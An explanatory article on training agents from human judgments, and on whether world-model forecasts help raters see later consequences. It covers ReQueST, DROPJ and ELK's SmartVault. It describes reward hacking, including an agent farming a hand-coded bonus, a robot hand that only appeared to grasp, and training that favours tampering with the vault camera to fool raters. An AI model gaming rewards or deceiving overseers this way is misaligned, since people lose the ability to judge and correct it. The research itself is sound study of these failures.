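# Showing human raters an agent's predicted future consequences

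## Why short clips are not enough, and what a forecast would add

People can train an AI system by judging what it does. In the best-known method, a person watches two short recordings of the system at work and picks the better one, and the system is trained on hundreds or thousands of these choices. A recording of a few seconds leaves out what happens afterwards, which is what people care about in many tasks. One proposed remedy is to also show the person a prediction of the later consequences, made by a neural network that has learned how the world responds to actions.

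The system being trained is an *agent*, which repeatedly receives observations, such as camera images, and responds with actions. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action for each observation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that gives every step a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. This works for a game with points, but it is unclear what the formula should be for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The usual substitute is a *reward model*, a second network that learns to predict the judgments of human *raters*. Its output then serves as the reward.

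### Comparing clips

Much of the later work builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players using human comparisons of short clips. Three processes ran at the same time. Software cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behavior and sent them to a rater, who marked one as better, declared a tie or clicked "can't tell". A reward model was trained on the comparisons collected so far. A standard algorithm adjusted the agent's policy toward behavior that the reward model scored highly, and the next clips came from this new behavior.

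A rater only picks a clip, while the agent needs a score at every step, and a formula connects the two. Add up the reward model's predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A and call the sum R(A). Do the same for clip B. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the two clips have equal sums, the predicted probability that the rater prefers clip A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's sum is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. The team also assumed that raters answer at random one time in ten, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. The sums include only the steps inside the clips.

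Raters saw very little of what the agents did. They made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps and each comparison showed two 25-step clips, so raters saw at most 275,000 steps, about half of one percent of the run. The reward model had to generalize to the rest. On the robot tasks, it did this well enough that the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

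Longer clips would show raters more but take longer to watch. The extended text of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) reports that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. Raters needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, but beyond a certain length, viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. The team chose the shortest length at which that held. The tradeoff gets worse as tasks get longer. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of driving, where a person would struggle to compare two trips that each last for hours. Recording an hour-long clip also requires the agent to act for that hour, so any damage it does happens before a rater can see the clip.

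Today companies use such comparisons mostly on text, where people and other AI models pick the better of two chatbot answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the mix of human and AI judgments as unknown for the latest models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

### Two stacks of boxes

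In a hypothetical case, a robot is tidying a storeroom, and a rater compares two clips of it, each two seconds long. In both clips, the arm sets a box squarely on top of three others and lets go. The robot keeps working after the clips end. An hour later, the stacks from clip A stand along a bare wall, while those from clip B block a fire exit that was just outside the picture.

Suppose the reward model gives each neat placement 3 points. The formula returns exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(3)), which is 50%, and replacing the 3 with any other number would give the same result. The clips give the rater no reason to prefer one either. The 2017 contractors were instructed to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and a rater who follows that instruction will click "tie". The method counts a tie as half a vote for each clip, so training pulls the two sums together and the reward model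 learns from this comparison to value the two stacks equally.

Raters can guess what happens after a clip ends, and they seem to do so. Christiano and colleagues found that people judging clips of the driving game Enduro rewarded any progress toward overtaking a car, and the agent that learned from their choices did better than one that learned from the game's own points. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of clips in which one car speeds toward a brick wall, with the clip ending just before the crash, and another car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any points, so the 2017 formula, which adds up the rewards in each clip, favors the first. Most people would probably prefer the second. Data from human raters in a grid world also suggest that people consider more than the rewards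 within a clip. A formula based on how far each action falls short of the best available one predicted their choices better than the sum of rewards did.

A rater's guess about what happens after a clip can end up in the learned reward. Suppose the rater notices that the row in clip B is creeping toward a door, and picks A. The formula has no term for what happens after the clip, so the reward model can fit this choice only by scoring something inside clip B lower, perhaps that patch of floor or the angle of the arm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes this problem for single-step clips, unlimited comparisons, and raters who weigh the future they anticipate. Under those conditions, the reward model learns the raters' estimate of each situation's future and treats it as the reward for being in that situation. In the paper's toy example,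 an agent has to pass through a penalized intermediate stage to reach a large but rare reward. When trained on the learned reward, it stays in the intermediate stage forever, which is the worst it could do by the true reward. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and anticipated future, which Marklund and colleagues expect to go wrong as well.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) changes the formula by adding a term to each clip's sum for what the rater expects to happen after the clip ends. It calls the total the bootstrapped return. A chess player may prefer clips in which the opponent's queen is captured, but only because capturing it tends to win games. With the extra term, the reward model can learn that winning is the whole goal and attribute the preference for capturing the queen to what the rater expects to follow. It can do so even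 if the rater's expectations are wrong. Assmus and colleagues use a similar term, the rater's estimate of how the policy shown in the clip would continue, and note that most of the literature still assumes the 2017 formula.

Changing the formula does not fix the storeroom comparison, however, because the rater lacks information about what happens in the next hour. The fire exit is outside the picture, so the rater expects the same future from both clips, and they tie with or without the extra term.

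Marklund and Van Roy describe the rater's expectation as a combination of the policy the rater imagines the agent following and the rules by which the rater imagines the world responding. A forecast replaces both with a model's output. The rater watches clip B and then a prediction of the next hour, in which boxes block the door, and so picks clip A. The rater still judges that a blocked exit is bad, but now relies on the model to predict that boxes will block it. If that prediction is wrong, the rater's choice may be wrong too.

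The forecast would come from a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from a situation and a sequence of actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An encoder compresses the current observation into a short list of numbers. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next list, and these two steps repeat. A decoder can turn each predicted list back into a picture. The resulting sequence of situations and actions is called a *rollout*. Oh uses the word only for imagined sequences, but roboticists also use it for real ones. A rollout's *horizon* is how far it reaches into the future. Many world models draw each prediction at random from a range of plausible ones, so two rollouts from the same start can differ, and a rater who watches one sees only one possible future.

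### What a forecast has to get right

A forecast of the storeroom depends first on what the robot will do next. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how well a separate network can predict an agent's actions. They trained four agents to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must move four boxes onto four targets and can push boxes but not pull them. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, by trying out moves in a learned world model before making one. DRC has no explicit planner but plays better when it gets more computation, which suggests that it does some sort of planning internally. IMPALA does not plan.

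The researchers then froze each agent and recorded up to 50,000 steps of play to train the predictors, with 10,000 more for testing. The first task was to predict the agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted only if all five were correct. For the second task, the researchers painted a random empty tile blue, which didn't affect the game, and the predictor had to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Besides the current position and action, the predictor received one of two aids: the agent's inner state, meaning its plan or its neuron activations, or a rollout of the agent in a learned world model.

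Explicit plans helped the predictor a great deal. It got all five moves right 87% of the time with MuZero's plan and 40% of the time without it, and Thinker's plans brought a similar gain. The activations of DRC and IMPALA helped moderately with the moves but not with the blue tile, probably because those networks encode little about a tile that earns no reward. Predictors given five-step simulations of DRC or IMPALA in the world model did better than those given MuZero's and Thinker's plans.

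But that world model was nearly perfect. The researchers then degraded it in three ways, by shrinking the network, cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves at random, and displaying the character slightly out of place. Accuracy in predicting moves then generally fell less with plans than with simulation. When a simulated position is garbled and unlike anything in the agent's training, the agent may act as it never would in the real game. For predictions about the blue tile, neither aid was consistently better.

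These numbers are good, but they cover only five moves in a puzzle, by a frozen agent that always takes its most probable action. At the 15 steps per second of the Atari clips, an hour is 54,000 steps. If each run of five moves were an independent trial at 87%, a forecast of just 100 moves would be right throughout about 6% of the time. That figure is too low for the storeroom, where the rater needs to know only where the boxes end up. Still, the study gives no reason to think the accuracy would hold over a much longer horizon. A predictor can also go out of date during training, because the agent changes with every update.

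An agent's plan is also harder to read when the agent does not state it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simple probes predicted an agent's next ten actions from its activations only slightly better than a baseline, apparently because the internal plan leaves open which path the agent will follow. For language-model agents, the decoder in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) predicts the whole plan at once, because a decoder that worked move by move could build a plausible plan from its own earlier guesses even if the agent's activations barely specified one. Other forecasters that predict step by step could have the same problem.

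A forecast can also be wrong about how the world responds. In the Sokoban study, the undersized world model let the agent push a box through a wall and left out the blue tile. The full-sized model kept the tile, helped by an extra training penalty that Chung and colleagues had added for any difference between predicted and real positions, whether or not it was relevant to reward. Similarly, if the robot's reward has never depended on a fire exit, its world model may leave the exit out, and the rater will see only a wall. Such errors matter more once an agent trains against the model, because the agent can learn to exploit them.

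Even a forecast that gets the agent's moves and the physics right can mislead if the footage does not match the real state of the room. Predicted footage shows only what the camera would capture, and a tall stack can hide the door. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 automatic evaluators on videos of real robots and found that none gave any signal when the decisive camera view was missing. Those evaluators judge recordings, but predicted footage can lack the decisive view too. An agent might also tamper with the camera so that the footage looks fine while boxes block the exit.

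Any scheme that shows forecasts to raters therefore raises three questions. The first is what data trained the forecaster, because its predictions deserve more trust in situations like those in its training data. The second is who chose the plan, because a search through many plans for the one with the best-looking forecast will tend to find the forecaster's mistakes. The third is whether anyone later compares the forecast with what happened. The answers are reassuring in the Sokoban study. The predictors learned from the same agent's real play, the agent picked its moves to solve the puzzle and gained nothing from the prediction, and the researchers checked the results against real games. In the storeroom example, checking the forecast would require someone to look at the door after an hour.

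## Asking people to rate imagined behavior: the ReQueST experiments

Recorded clips show damage only after an agent has caused it. In 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and DeepMind proposed using a world model to generate footage of the damage and asking people to rate that footage instead. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It was an early way to train an agent from people's judgments of a model's predictions, though the researchers wanted to avoid accidents during training rather than to show raters a more distant future.

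### From random driving to a finished agent

ReQueST begins by training a world model on experience that nobody has rated. In the experiments with images of driving, this experience came from an agent acting at random. The model estimates the probability of each starting situation and of each next situation after a given action. Multiplying these estimates gives p(τ), the probability of a whole rollout, or trajectory, τ.

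Software then uses this model to compose a trajectory, and the user labels every step of it as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels. They differ only in their random starting values, so where they disagree, the labels collected so far are not enough to determine the answer. Together they form the reward model, which averages their probabilities for each label, multiplies each average by a fixed value and adds the results. In the driving game, a good step was worth 10, an unsafe one −1 and a neutral one 0. A step with a 70% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe therefore gets a reward of 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 6.9. The software composes new trajectories using the updated networks, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied.

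The agent needs no further training after that. It searches the world model for the sequence of actions with the highest total predicted reward, carries out the first action, observes the result and searches again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. The same world model helped produce the clips the user saw, so an error in it can mislead both the user and, later, the agent.

### Choosing what to show

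Most randomly imagined trajectories would teach the reward model little. For each query, ReQueST searches for the trajectory that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how useful a label for the trajectory would be. The second term falls as the trajectory becomes less probable under the world model, and λ sets the weight of this term. Suppose a strange trajectory has a J of 10 and a log p of −20, while an ordinary one has 6 and −5. The strange trajectory scores higher when λ is 0.1, by 8 to 5.5, but the ordinary one scores higher when λ is 0.5, by 3.5 to 0.

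Ideally, J would measure how much a label improves the agent's performance. Computing that would mean averaging over everything a retrained agent might do, so Reddy and colleagues used four substitutes. Each round produces one query for each substitute.

| Kind of query | What J(τ) measures | What it showed in the driving game, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How far the four networks' predictions lie from their average | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
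| High reward | Total predicted reward | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Low reward | Total predicted reward with a minus sign | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty | Average distance from trajectories the user has already labeled | The car stands still, which few earlier clips showed |

At λ = 0, the search may string together situations that could never follow one another, so a query is closer to a picture of a hypothetical place than to a forecast. The user sees a full forecast only at λ = ∞, where each situation must be the one the world model predicts from the previous situation and action.

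### Why show the highest-scoring trajectories

The high-reward queries can catch mistakes in the reward model before the agent acts on them. An agent seeks out whatever the reward model scores highly, so if the model gives a high score to something useless or dangerous, the agent will tend to find it. This is known as *reward hacking*. Labels on ordinary behavior may never correct the mistake, because ordinary behavior may never include anything like it. High-reward queries come from much the same search, run ahead of time on imagined behavior, and a person then labels the result. If the person disagrees with the score, the new label corrects the reward model where an agent would have exploited it.

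This happened in one of the tests, in which a dot moves around a square and has to reach a circular goal while avoiding a circular trap. The first examples contained neutral positions in the lower left and a few good ones farther up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated that positions even farther in that direction were also good, so the first high-reward queries clustered in the upper right corner, well past the goal. After the user labeled those positions neutral, the queries moved into the goal. By the end, the model rarely classified a neutral or unsafe position as good.

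It is less clear that the high-reward queries were necessary. When Reddy and colleagues removed one kind of query at a time, only removing the uncertainty queries hurt performance in this task. In the driving game, removing the low-reward queries hurt most, because the car seldom left the road in the other clips. The remaining queries may have covered the same mistakes as the high-reward ones.

The check also misses errors in the world model, because it tests only the reward model. If the world model wrongly predicts that a car can take a sharp bend at full speed, a high-reward query will show a clean turn. The user will label it good, which would be correct if the car could really make the turn.

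### Tests with simulated users

No person labeled anything in the 2019 tests. A program with access to the right answers stood in for the user, in three tasks.

The simplest task was to recognize handwritten digits. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. The image model had learned from all ten, so the search could generate the missing digits and request labels for them. This method beat training on real images of 5 to 9, as one would expect. An intermediate λ worked best, because somewhat unrealistic images were informative.

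In the navigation task, the dot started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right, close to the trap, during the test. Two baseline methods collected labels only on real movements in the training environment, either random or made by an agent optimizing the current reward model. Neither method encountered the trap, so their reward models detected none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. A chart in the researchers' summary, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), shows that the agent succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time, so it sometimes stayed safe without reaching the goal.

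These are the study's most striking numbers, but they provide little evidence about forecasts. The researchers wrote the rules of motion for this task by hand instead of learning them. Each query was a single jump from the starting point to any position in the square, with λ at 0. They describe the setup as a "sanity check", built so that λ = 0 should work and λ = ∞ should fail, and they tried no values in between. The reward model also learned from labels on positions drawn evenly from the whole square, only more slowly. The test shows the value of asking about places the agent has not been, but not that a user can rely on a model to predict what happens there.

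The third task, Car Racing, is a simple video game seen from above, and here ReQueST learned its world model from images. Each query covered 50 steps, or about 1.5 seconds of driving. ReQueST's agent peaked near 1,700 points, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. The best setting was λ = ∞. The training and test tracks were alike, so strange situations were less useful, and clips that strayed from the world model's predictions were hard to interpret.

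Imagined clips had an advantage over real recordings only for situations that the recordings lacked. When the researchers tested the digit and navigation reward models in the same environment that had supplied the baselines' data, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse.

### Human contractors in a 3D arena

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried the method with real people. Their agent saw a small arena from a first-person view and had to eat apples by walking up to them. Two apples lay in the open, and a third stood behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. An episode lasted at most 900 steps, about 15 seconds.

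The experiments used two kinds of danger. In the cliff-edge version, the arena had no walls, and the agent could fall off. In the dangerous-blocks version, the distance between two red blocks on the floor determined the reward that an ordinary learning agent would receive, so such an agent could raise its reward by pushing the blocks apart, without eating anything. Each version came in three sizes, and the smaller arenas left less room to avoid the danger.

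Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring. They were told to look at everything from as many angles as possible and to keep away from the edge and the blocks. They produced 15,000 trajectories, or about ten million frames. A network trained on this data learned to predict future images from past images and a list of actions. Its training penalized errors up to 150 steps ahead so that long rollouts would stay coherent.

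Rating imagined clips took another ten person-hours. Each clip was 50 frames long, less than a second of play. The contractor drew a *reward sketch*, a curve beneath the video whose height at each frame shows how well the agent is doing. The researchers told the contractor to draw the curve at zero when no apple was in view, raise it as the agent approached one, and drop it to the lowest possible value as soon as the agent came too close to an edge or a block. The first 500 sketches covered clips of random actions. The researchers fitted a reward model to these and then searched for action sequences with very high or very low predicted reward, which supplied another 200 clips. They did not use the uncertainty or novelty queries.

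The finished agent imagined 128 random action sequences, each 100 steps long. It carried out the first 50 actions of the best one and then planned again.

#### Falls, apples and blocks

The experiments compared ReQueST with a standard learner that received the true rewards and learned by trial and error. In the cliff-edge arenas, this learner eventually ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times during training. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of which happened when contractors slipped while exploring. An agent that moved at random ate about one apple and fell off in half of its episodes.

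Rahtz and colleagues then discarded every exploration that contained an accident, trained new world models on the rest and collected new sketches. The agents remained about as safe as before. The new world models had no examples of a fall to learn from, but they only had to show the edge coming closer. The contractor knew the agent could fall and marked the approach as bad. Safety in this experiment came from a short, fairly accurate prediction and a person's own knowledge of what would follow. This requires less of the model than the storeroom case, where the rater needs it to predict the consequence.

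In the dangerous-blocks arenas, the standard learner pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the episode ended, and it barely learned to eat apples. Only ReQueST produced agents that could do the task. Their reward came from the sketches, so they gained nothing by moving the blocks. They still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where avoiding them was difficult. The contractors knew from their instructions that the red blocks were bad, so the result shows that people can steer an agent away from a kind of tampering they have been told about. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may tamper in ways that people cannot recognize.

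The form of the ratings mattered too. With the 2019 labels of good, unsafe and neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed it eating one. A sketch provides information even when the agent only turns toward an apple.

More data helped the two networks to different degrees. The researchers trained world models on up to 100,000 trajectories of random movement, and prediction error fell smoothly as the dataset grew. Agent performance, however, stopped improving after about 250 sketches, so exploration was the more demanding part. Even with the largest dataset, the predicted images had visible flaws, which the researchers suspected were due more to the network's design than to a shortage of data.

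#### What went wrong

The appendix to the 2022 study describes the failures. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and some long rollouts degraded into a jumble of colors. The predicted reward fluctuated along with the picture, and in rare cases the reward model failed to detect an apple in plain view. In one episode the agent turned away from an apple. The researchers looked through the futures it had imagined and found that it had simulated walking to the apple, but the reward model had predicted no reward for that plan.

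The instructions told contractors to sketch a score of zero when a clip was too blurry to follow. This is sensible for a confused rater, but zero is also the score for facing a harmless wall and is far better than the score for a visible edge. An agent that learns from such sketches therefore has no incentive to avoid futures that its world model cannot render clearly.

Another failure came from a rule the researchers wrote by hand. The sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, so the best strategy would have been to stand beside one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears into the agent. The agent sometimes collected the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and turning back.

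High-reward queries should in principle catch such a trick, but only if the search that produces them maximizes the same objective as the deployed agent. According to the published pseudocode, the search maximized only the reward model's output, while the deployed agent also pursued the bonus. The contractor was therefore checking behavior optimized for a slightly different objective from the agent's.

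Ideally, people could also watch the finished agent in the learned simulator before deploying it. Rahtz and colleagues say their world models were not good enough for this, because the rollouts did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely. They instead chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the arena itself, which they point out would not be an option for a dangerous real-world task.

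Neither study tested a forecast that would surprise the rater. The clips lasted a second or two at most, and the danger was visible in them. In some tasks, there is no visible warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe in an instant, and Rahtz and colleagues suggest that a world model might have to learn from dropped plastic cups instead. In other tasks, like the one in the storeroom, things go wrong an hour later and out of view.

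### People rating imagined clips since then

The most direct successor is *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), which reran ReQueST on Car Racing with a real user and found it slow. The software took more than three minutes to compose each 50-step clip, which meant about four hours of waiting for the 75 clips used for one of the best models.

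The researchers therefore let a person compose the clips by driving inside the world model with the arrow keys, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each were enough. With the same three labels as before, agents trained on these clips scored higher than ReQueST's, though the evidence for the difference was weak (p = 0.06). The clips were also more varied. But a person only drives into the mistakes that occur to them, whereas a high-reward query can reveal one that nobody had thought of. They suggest that a few rounds of automatic search could follow the human driving.

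The full method, DROPJ, goes back to comparing clips, each now 20 steps long. The user first judges whether each clip is safe and states a preference only if both are. When one clip is unsafe, the reward model's target is a 100% probability that the user prefers the other. For an ordinary preference, the target is only 75%, so the reward model is pushed harder to separate safe clips from unsafe ones. After 500 comparisons, or about an hour of rating, the agents drove on the grass significantly less than agents trained on plain preferences. They slowed down in turns and scored somewhat fewer points as a result.

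This study also has the best evidence on how well people can interpret imagined footage. Two people went through the same 600 comparisons. Both skipped 172, and only one skipped another 38, so more than a third of the comparisons did not get two answers. Some clips in the skipped comparisons were ambiguous, while others contained hallucinations, which are visible artifacts of an imperfect world model. When both people answered, they disagreed on only 6 of the 293 comparisons where at least one clip showed danger, but on 22 of the 97 where both clips were safe.

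The low disagreement about danger is encouraging, because those errors do a lot of damage. DROPJ still worked after the researchers scrambled 60% of the answers about safe pairs, but broke down when more than about 15% of the answers about danger were wrong. But a skip button helps only with flaws that people notice. If the world model draws a plausible road where there would really be grass, both raters will confidently agree on the wrong answer.

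Raters also continued to predict what would happen after a clip ended. In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, they marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle but had not yet reached it. This made the agents safer, but it also means that the ratings mixed the model's prediction with the rater's own.

#### Doubting the world model

ReQueST's objective has no way to tell when the world model is wrong. The term λ log p(τ) favors trajectories that the model considers probable, and the model may be confident and mistaken. Sim-OPRL, the method that Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose, trains several world models on the same recordings and treats disagreement between them as a warning. When it picks imagined trajectories to compare, it looks for pairs on which the reward models disagree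 and avoids regions where the world models do. The final policy maximizes

predicted reward − λ_R × (reward disagreement) − λ_T × (world-model disagreement)

with λ_R and λ_T setting the strength of the two penalties. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, the method needed about 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best possible result on a 100-point scale. The better of two methods that compared recorded trajectories needed about 642. A method that could try out policies in the true environment needed only 75, so real experience was still worth much more than imagined experience where it was available. Several world models can also share a gap in their data and agree on the same wrong prediction.

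Raters could help fix errors in the world model if they were asked about them. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, give the example of a maze in which one imagined route reaches the goal in seven steps and another takes three by passing through a wall. A rater asked which route does the task better may well pick the shortcut, which reinforces the world model's mistake. *RENEW* proposes asking which route is more physically realistic and using the answers to correct the world model itself.

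Their results are preliminary. A program gave all the answers in place of human raters, and each clip showed a single step. Learning a world model from scratch took about a million comparisons to reach the accuracy that 1,000 recorded steps provide. Repairing an existing model took far fewer comparisons. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 comparisons, aimed at places where several copies of the model disagreed, raised accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%. The approach targets errors that anyone can spot, such as objects passing through walls. It would not show a rater whether a robot will really have blocked a door an hour from now.

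Robotics researchers already train robots on people's judgments of imagined behavior. In *Ctrl-World* (2025), people label a robot arm's imagined rollouts as successes or failures, and the arm's policy then learns from the successes. This works only if the real arm would also have succeeded. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robots, calls this property *outcome preservation*, meaning that the generated rollout succeeds or fails as the real execution would have. For example, a person watching only the generated video can judge whether the arm puts a cup on a shelf, but can't directly tell whether the real arm would have done so.

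## Predicted camera footage of a guarded diamond

A forecast can mislead a rater even when it is completely accurate. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault to show how this could happen. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Christiano, who was also first author of the 2017 paper on comparing clips.

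### How the vault picks its actions

The SmartVault is a building that houses a diamond and is full of sensors and devices for stopping thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to work all the devices, so an AI system works them. The system's world model, called the *predictor*, takes in the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera would record. People judge how good the outcomes look in the predicted footage, and a reward model learns from their judgments. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage the reward model scores highest.

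ReQueST's agents chose their actions in much the same way, but a person could easily follow what they were doing. The vault's best plans may be long sequences of actions that make no sense to its owner. A forecast seems most useful for plans like these, because a rater who doesn't understand how a plan works can still see whether the diamond is on its pedestal at the end.

### Why an accurate forecast can mislead

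A plan might keep the thief out, let the thief leave with the diamond while a convincing copy sits on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an introduction for general readers, the thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. An accurate predictor will predict footage of a diamond, because that is what the camera will record. Raters like this footage, so the search may pick a plan that allows this.

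The search can choose a plan that fakes the footage without any intent to deceive, because it only ranks predicted videos. It may even rank the fake above a real defense. Suppose the best real defense stops 95 thieves out of 100. The predictor then predicts footage of an empty pedestal 5% of the time, while a photo of the diamond placed over the lens shows a diamond every time.

Comparing the forecast with the recording afterwards would not reveal the theft, because the two videos would match. The match would also give the owner more reason to trust the predictor. To discover the theft, someone has to go and look at the pedestal. A better predictor would make fewer errors, which are a separate danger, but it would not reveal the theft either, because it would forecast the taped photo more accurately.

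Something similar happened in 2017, when people judged a simulated robot hand's attempts to grasp an object and the hand learned only to appear to grasp it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) mention the episode in *When Your AIs Deceive You* as an early case of evaluators misreading what they saw. An image from a single camera may not show whether a hand is around an object or just in front of it. The raters were watching recorded behavior rather than a forecast, so the illusion required only training that rewarded whatever looked right on camera, not a sophisticated planner.

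### What training rewards when raters see only part of the scene

Lang and colleagues worked out what ordinary training on comparisons does in such cases. In their model, the agent has access to the full situation, but the person sees only observations, such as camera images or a log file. The person forms a belief about what happened from these observations and prefers the clip with the higher expected reward under that belief. The training algorithm treats the person's choices as if the person had seen everything.

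Let J be the average true value of a policy's behavior and J_obs the average value it appears to have to the person. With unlimited comparisons, training finds the policy with the highest J_obs. The gap between the two values comes from the person's mistakes:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

E⁺ is the average amount by which the person overestimates the behavior, counting underestimates as zero, and E⁻ is the average underestimate, counting overestimates as zero.

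Now suppose that no policy both looks best and is truly best. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so E⁺ − E⁻ must grow, which means that E⁺ rises, E⁻ falls, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in E⁺ that makes a policy look better *deceptive inflation*, and a fall in E⁻ accompanied by a loss of true value *overjustification*. They prove that the best-looking policy must show at least one of the two if the same situation always produces the same observation.

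Suppose a safe diamond is worth 10 points and a stolen one 0. Locking the doors works 80% of the time, and the camera shows the result truthfully, so the true value J and the apparent value J_obs are both 8. If the agent instead puts a photo of the diamond over the lens, the thief always gets the diamond, so J is 0. A trusting rater sees a diamond every time, so J_obs is 10, and training favors the photo. Training would still favor the photo with a more suspicious rater. If the rater thinks any diamond on camera has only a 50% chance of being real, the apparent values fall to 4 for the locks and 5 for the photo.

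Suspicion does help when honest behavior looks different. In one of the study's examples, an agent installing software can suppress error messages, and the person reads only the log. If the person is suspicious enough of a log that doesn't mention the installation, the agent learns to install the software with normal logging. In a case of overjustification, a vault might move the diamond from a strong safe to a pedestal, where the rater can see it but it is easier to steal.

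Lang and colleagues tested a way to correct for the rater's limited view in four small simulations, where the training algorithm knew exactly what the simulated person would believe after each observation. The agent learned the truly best behavior in three of them, though the researchers attributed one success to luck. In the fourth, it kept hiding errors. The person's choices there depended only on the average value of two outcomes that looked identical, so the algorithm could not learn how the person valued each one. Similarly, a real diamond in the vault and a perfect fake produce the same video, so people's judgments of that video cannot teach the system how much worse the fake is.

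A perfect forecast gives the rater this same partial view earlier, so the rater still needs another source of information about what is off camera.

### Asking the predictor

Christiano, Cotra and Xu propose getting this information from the predictor itself. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the photo that will cover the lens. ARC calls such information *latent knowledge* because it affects the model's predictions but does not appear in them. The argument is weaker for the diamond than for the photo, because once something covers the lens, an efficient predictor might compute only what the camera will record and not whether the diamond is still there.

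The proposed remedy is a *reporter*, a second output attached to the predictor that answers questions in plain language. Along with the footage, the rater gets an answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and can reject the plan if the answer is no, without understanding how the theft would work. The report also uses such answers in a proposal for judging far-future outcomes.

To train the reporter, people would label situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. A weaker AI could operate the vault for this purpose. It might sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these situations will also answer correctly when people can't tell what happened.

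### Two reporters with the same training score

The report describes two ways the reporter might learn to answer questions. A *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's internal picture of the situation and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage.

In a small made-up example, the predictor tracks where the diamond is and what covers the lens. The question is always whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

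| Plan | Where the diamond ends up | Predicted footage | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | On the pedestal | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the door open | In the thief's bag | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Tape up a crooked photo | In the thief's bag | A photo with tape around it | No | No | No |
| Install a flawless screen | In the thief's bag | A diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

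Only the first three plans appear in training, and both reporters answer every example of them correctly. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, and neither reporter makes any on these examples, so training doesn't favor the direct translator. Which one the network learns depends on other things, such as which is easier to learn.

The two differ on the fourth plan. With a human simulator, the rater sees footage of a diamond and the reporter answers "yes". The search can therefore still find plans that get approved because they fool people, and the reporter adds only false reassurance.

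Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose the people get 5 of the 1,000 answers wrong, in ways that can be predicted from the footage. Training then favors the human simulator, because it can reproduce the mistakes and match all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 995.

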